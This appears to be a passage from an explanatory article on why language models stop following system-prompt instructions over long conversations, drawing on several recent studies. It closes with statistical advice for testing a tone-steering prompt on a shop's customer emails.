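*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording 262 decision problems produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models put a particular subject's interests first. Two LLM judges had already rejected rewrites that changed the meaning. Because the result is an average, changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

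### Instructions in long conversations

A model may stop following an instruction as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and let them talk. Both Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. Llama-2 also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could not see. This fits the evidence account, because each message from the other chatbot was an example of the instructed behaviour.

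Newer models show the same decline over longer conversations. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. The user set a requirement in the first message, such as avoiding pronouns. By the last turn, average accuracy had fallen by 26%. It fell by 38% when the user set three requirements at the start and the reply had to meet all of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one requirement but 25% with three.

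Accuracy fell by 63% when the user added the requirements one at a time. Part of that fall came from the number of requirements, which rose from one to three. If the model met each requirement 80% of the time independently, it would meet all three only 51% of the time. But accuracy was also lower than when the user gave all three requirements at the start, so adding them later seems to make the task harder.

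The fading is better established than its cause. Li and colleagues proposed that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows, where attention is the weight the model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They found that the weight on the system prompt dropped from turn to turn, but they measured this on a smaller Llama-2 model and noted that the drop was only correlated with the drift. Artificially increasing the weight helped, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove that lost attention caused the original drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) also discusses competing content in the conversation and a tendency to please the user as possible causes.

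The content of a conversation can affect a model's answers, apart from any effect of its length. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models unrelated questions at several points in a long programming session. In a new chat, a model might say it has no favourite programming language, but after the session it might name Python. As a control, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and structure. On questions related to coding, 17 models behaved less like their usual assistant selves after the real session than after the filler, by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

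This difference often appeared early and did not keep growing, which a gradual loss of attention would not explain well. Shuffled text and text from other sessions had similar effects, so the details of a session may not matter much. But Ding and colleagues studied a manner that models learned in training, and instructions in a system prompt may fade for other reasons.

The subject of a conversation may matter too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that three models' internal states moved away from the usual assistant pattern most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed stable in conversations about coding. The coding result seems to conflict with that of Ding and colleagues, but the studies measured different things, and ordinary chats about code differ from long sessions in which a model edits files and runs programs.

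Reminders often help. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instructions at the end of a prompt in many cases restores compliance to 90–100%. In Canaverde and colleagues' tests, replacing an old requirement with a new one brought accuracy back to its starting level, but accuracy then fell faster than before. A short reminder restored the model's usual assistant manner in most of Ding and colleagues' tests, though results from their control messages suggest that almost any interruption may have some of this effect.

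### How to test a steering prompt

For these reasons, the bicycle shop's owner should test the instruction to be "slightly less formal" on many real emails, including complaints and messages with spelling mistakes. The owner should give the model the same order records and shop policies that it will receive in use, and generate a reply to each email with and without the instruction. Sorting the results by how formal the reply is without the instruction would show whether the instruction fails mainly on emails that already get very formal replies.

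If the software picks tokens partly at random, the owner also needs several replies per email. The amount of chance variation depends on what the owner measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, while differences between repeated runs explained about 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4% of the variance and differences between repeated runs about 34%.

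More emails are usually more useful than more repetitions. Let σ_q be the standard deviation of the instruction's true effect across emails, and σ_e the standard deviation that chance adds to one comparison of a reply with and without it. With n emails and r comparisons for each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(σ_q²/n + σ_e²/(nr)).

Suppose formality is scored on a 100-point scale. The instruction's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across emails (σ_q), and repeated comparisons on the same email have a standard deviation of 15 points (σ_e). With 300 comparisons, the standard error of the average effect is about 1.3 points for 100 emails compared three times each, but 3.3 points for ten emails compared 30 times each.

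Repetition is still necessary to measure the spread. With one comparison per email, the observed effects would have a standard deviation of about √(100 + 225) = 18 points, although that of the true effects is only 10. Averaging three comparisons per email would reduce the observed figure to about 13. Without repetition, the owner might blame the instruction for differences that are mostly due to chance.

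The owner should also try several wordings, such as "a little more relaxed" and "slightly less formal". If their averages are similar but they fail on different emails, comparing only the averages understates how much the wording matters. The owner should then check the best wording on new emails, because it may have scored best partly by luck.

An average can hide inconsistent effects, so the results should also include the spread, the share of replies that moved the wrong way, and separate figures for the most sensitive kinds of email.

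For long conversations, the owner can borrow a method from Li and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues, who copied a conversation at different points and put a test question into each copy so that one test could not affect the next. The owner could do this after 1, 10 and 30 messages, with and without a reminder.

Even without the long conversations, testing three wordings and a baseline on 100 emails, with three replies per email for each, requires 1,200 replies. An LLM judge could score them, but the owner should read a sample, including some of the replies that moved furthest in the wrong direction.
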